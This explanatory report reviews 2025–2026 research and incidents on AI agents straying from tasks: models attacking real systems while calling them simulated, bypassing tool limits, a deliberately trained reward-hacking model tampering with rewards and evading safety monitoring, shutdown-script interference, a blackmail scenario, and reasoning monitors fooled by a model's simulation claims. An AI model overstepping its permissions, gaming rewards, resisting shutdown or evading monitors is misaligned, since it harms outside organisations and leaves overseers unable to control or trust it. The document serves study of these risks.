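A misunderstanding may not fully explain the incidents, though it seemed to at first. Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted that it believed this. The company then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, editing the evidence the model saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the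 same computer outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise them as real.

Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing a narrow task. Trying to succeed therefore seems to have encouraged the model to misread the situation, so the two explanations don't really compete. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most of the reruns.

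Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, and no attempts to evade oversight. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents this severe, though many of those transcripts came from settings with no opportunity for such an attack. But when Anthropic recreated the opportunity in a simulated challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent.

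Agents also strayed from their tasks in smaller ways during more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases, it reached data that required a token or a fee, or got round limits on the tool it used to read web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

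Anthropic says that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones. Most look like shortcuts to information or access. When a few extra steps turn failure into success, the reward comes within minutes, so even a nearly myopic agent would have a reason to take them. The cases are therefore evidence that agents go beyond their permissions, but not that they have long planning horizons.

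### Training a model to cheat

Incidents alone cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tested this directly at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments, all of which they knew a model could cheat on. They compared the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, with the same model before training.

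The tests included simulations of the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. In one, Hacker-Opus learned that its internet access was real and that it must not attack anything outside the test. It attacked other organisations' systems anyway, after describing them as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus carried out the attack to get the answer key. Before the training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

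Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat. Its reasoning showed a strong desire to score highly or satisfy the grader. It behaved well when a test had no clear grader or no way to earn reward through misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of interest in reward beyond the current episode, and describe it as seeking reward within the episode.

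Hacker-Opus is the best available evidence that training can produce something like a reward maximiser, and that such a system will do serious harm outside its task when that raises its score. It attacked outside companies to raise its score on one evaluation, which is evidence that neither requires a long-term goal. The case therefore supports the argument's claims about reward but not those about planning beyond the episode.

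The experiment has two weaknesses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that another language model simulated every result of Hacker-Opus's actions, so no real system was at risk. The training environments were also deliberately bad, and the company's released models behaved better in the same simulations. But ordinary training differs only in degree. When Anthropic checked its regular environments that spring, it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems that included opportunities to cheat.

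In February, the company had also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that never mentioned one. OpenAI reports similar reasoning in versions of several leading models saved during training, which, without special prompting, reason explicitly about what the grader wants.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how far cheating spreads to other behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat in real coding environments also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. They had first given it documents about cheating. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked in that study: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during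 training that cheating was acceptable. The last, known as inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the model from learning to see itself as a wrongdoer.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model that cheated frequently after reinforcement learning alone but did not become broadly misaligned. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, a study of open models by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports some misalignment of the kind Anthropic had found. Whether cheating leads to broader misalignment seems to depend on the model and on what it learned beforehand, so nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour elsewhere from how often it cheats.

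### Loopholes and games

Smaller experiments make it easier to see what a model learns. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained language models in four games, each with a loophole. The loopholes let a model score well by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, by copying text to satisfy an automatic measure, by editing a score it could access, or by claiming more confidence than its answers warranted.

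The models often found these loopholes without being told to look for them, and their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved. What they learned carried over to other settings only to a limited extent, but it also passed to other models trained on their outputs. In several cases, habits lasted longer when models learned them through reinforcement learning than when they learned them by copying.

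Training on a narrow game can change a model's wider dispositions too. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that cooperated. The model learned to betray the partner, and afterwards it was more selfish in a game about dividing money and in tests of social attitudes. Selfishness spread beyond the original game rather than ability, and the model did not seek wider competence to win that game.

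*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text games for language models. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. It saw the grid, its own identity and the available actions, but no description of the goal or the safety rules. In some environments, the agent's score differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want.

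One such environment contains a shortcut through a hazardous area, which a supervisor sometimes watches. Another contains a square that may interrupt the agent, and the hidden score rewards it for not avoiding the interruption. The average scores were:

| Model | Shortcut: observed | Shortcut: hidden | Interruption: observed | Interruption: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −46.6 | −45.9 |
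| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not waiting to misbehave unobserved. The last model got its excellent hidden score for interruption by accident. It mistook the interruption square for an object to collect, walked into it, and after the shutdown decided that the object "must have been picked up". Anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought it accepted human control.

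A model that misunderstands its task can also look worse than it is. In a racing environment, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. Çağatan and Zhao stress that this was still below the 48 that the Thinking model reached without that instruction. Even so, the missing instruction accounted for a large part of the Instruct model's failure.

They then trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the environments. Reinforcement learning raised the observed score but not the hidden one, because the models settled early on a strategy that worked reasonably well and never discovered the safer alternatives. This failure of exploration is almost the opposite of the danger in the argument about long horizons, in which a maximiser keeps looking for something better.

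### Refusing to shut down

Experiments on shutdown have the same problem of interpretation. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of questions. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next question would run a script to shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models did so by interfering with the script.

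Avoiding shutdown could have helped the model finish its questions, a benefit within the episode, as in the case of Hacker-Opus. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation in July 2025. The models were told both to complete the questions and to allow the shutdown, and may not have known which instruction mattered more. When the researchers added that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models they tested complied.

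This is strong evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original result. A model that valued its own survival probably would not give it up because of one clearer sentence, unless it valued obedience more. Palisade later tested 13 models and found that some still interfered after an explicit instruction not to, so ambiguity cannot explain all of the interference. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for 12 of those models could equally be evidence against widespread resistance.

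Another possible cause of self-preserving behaviour is imitation of training text. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic used for testing in 2025, Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now attributes this mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. Anthropic says that newer models no longer do it. If the explanation is right, the threats came from imitating a familiar character rather than from reasoning that survival would bring more reward.

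### The missing experiment on horizons

No published study appears to train language-model agents over different horizons and measure how much influence each group seeks beyond its task. The closest results come from toy environments, such as the MONA grid, where only far-sighted agents blocked the camera. Qi and colleagues varied whether a model had trained on environments that rewarded cheating, but not the length of its episodes.

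Such a study could use the riskless warehouse detour, which increases total reward only over horizons of more than 100 steps. Researchers could train three groups of copies of one model on episodes of 80, 120 and 200 steps, with the detour available to all. If the copies learn to maximise reward, those trained on 80-step episodes should ignore the detour and the others should take it. If all three groups take it at the same rate, something other than horizon length is responsible.

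A second test could give the first group 200 steps to work with after training. If those agents then began to take the detour, they would have learned to plan as far ahead as a task allows, and limiting the length of training episodes would offer little protection. The incidents cannot show whether this is the case, because they differ in model, task, restrictions and length all at once.

The models may still have the motives in the argument, even though no larger disaster has occurred. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This amounts to a judgement that an attempt at the detour would probably fail.

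METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's own tests give some reason for that doubt. The company tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, and the monitors also classified it as simulated.
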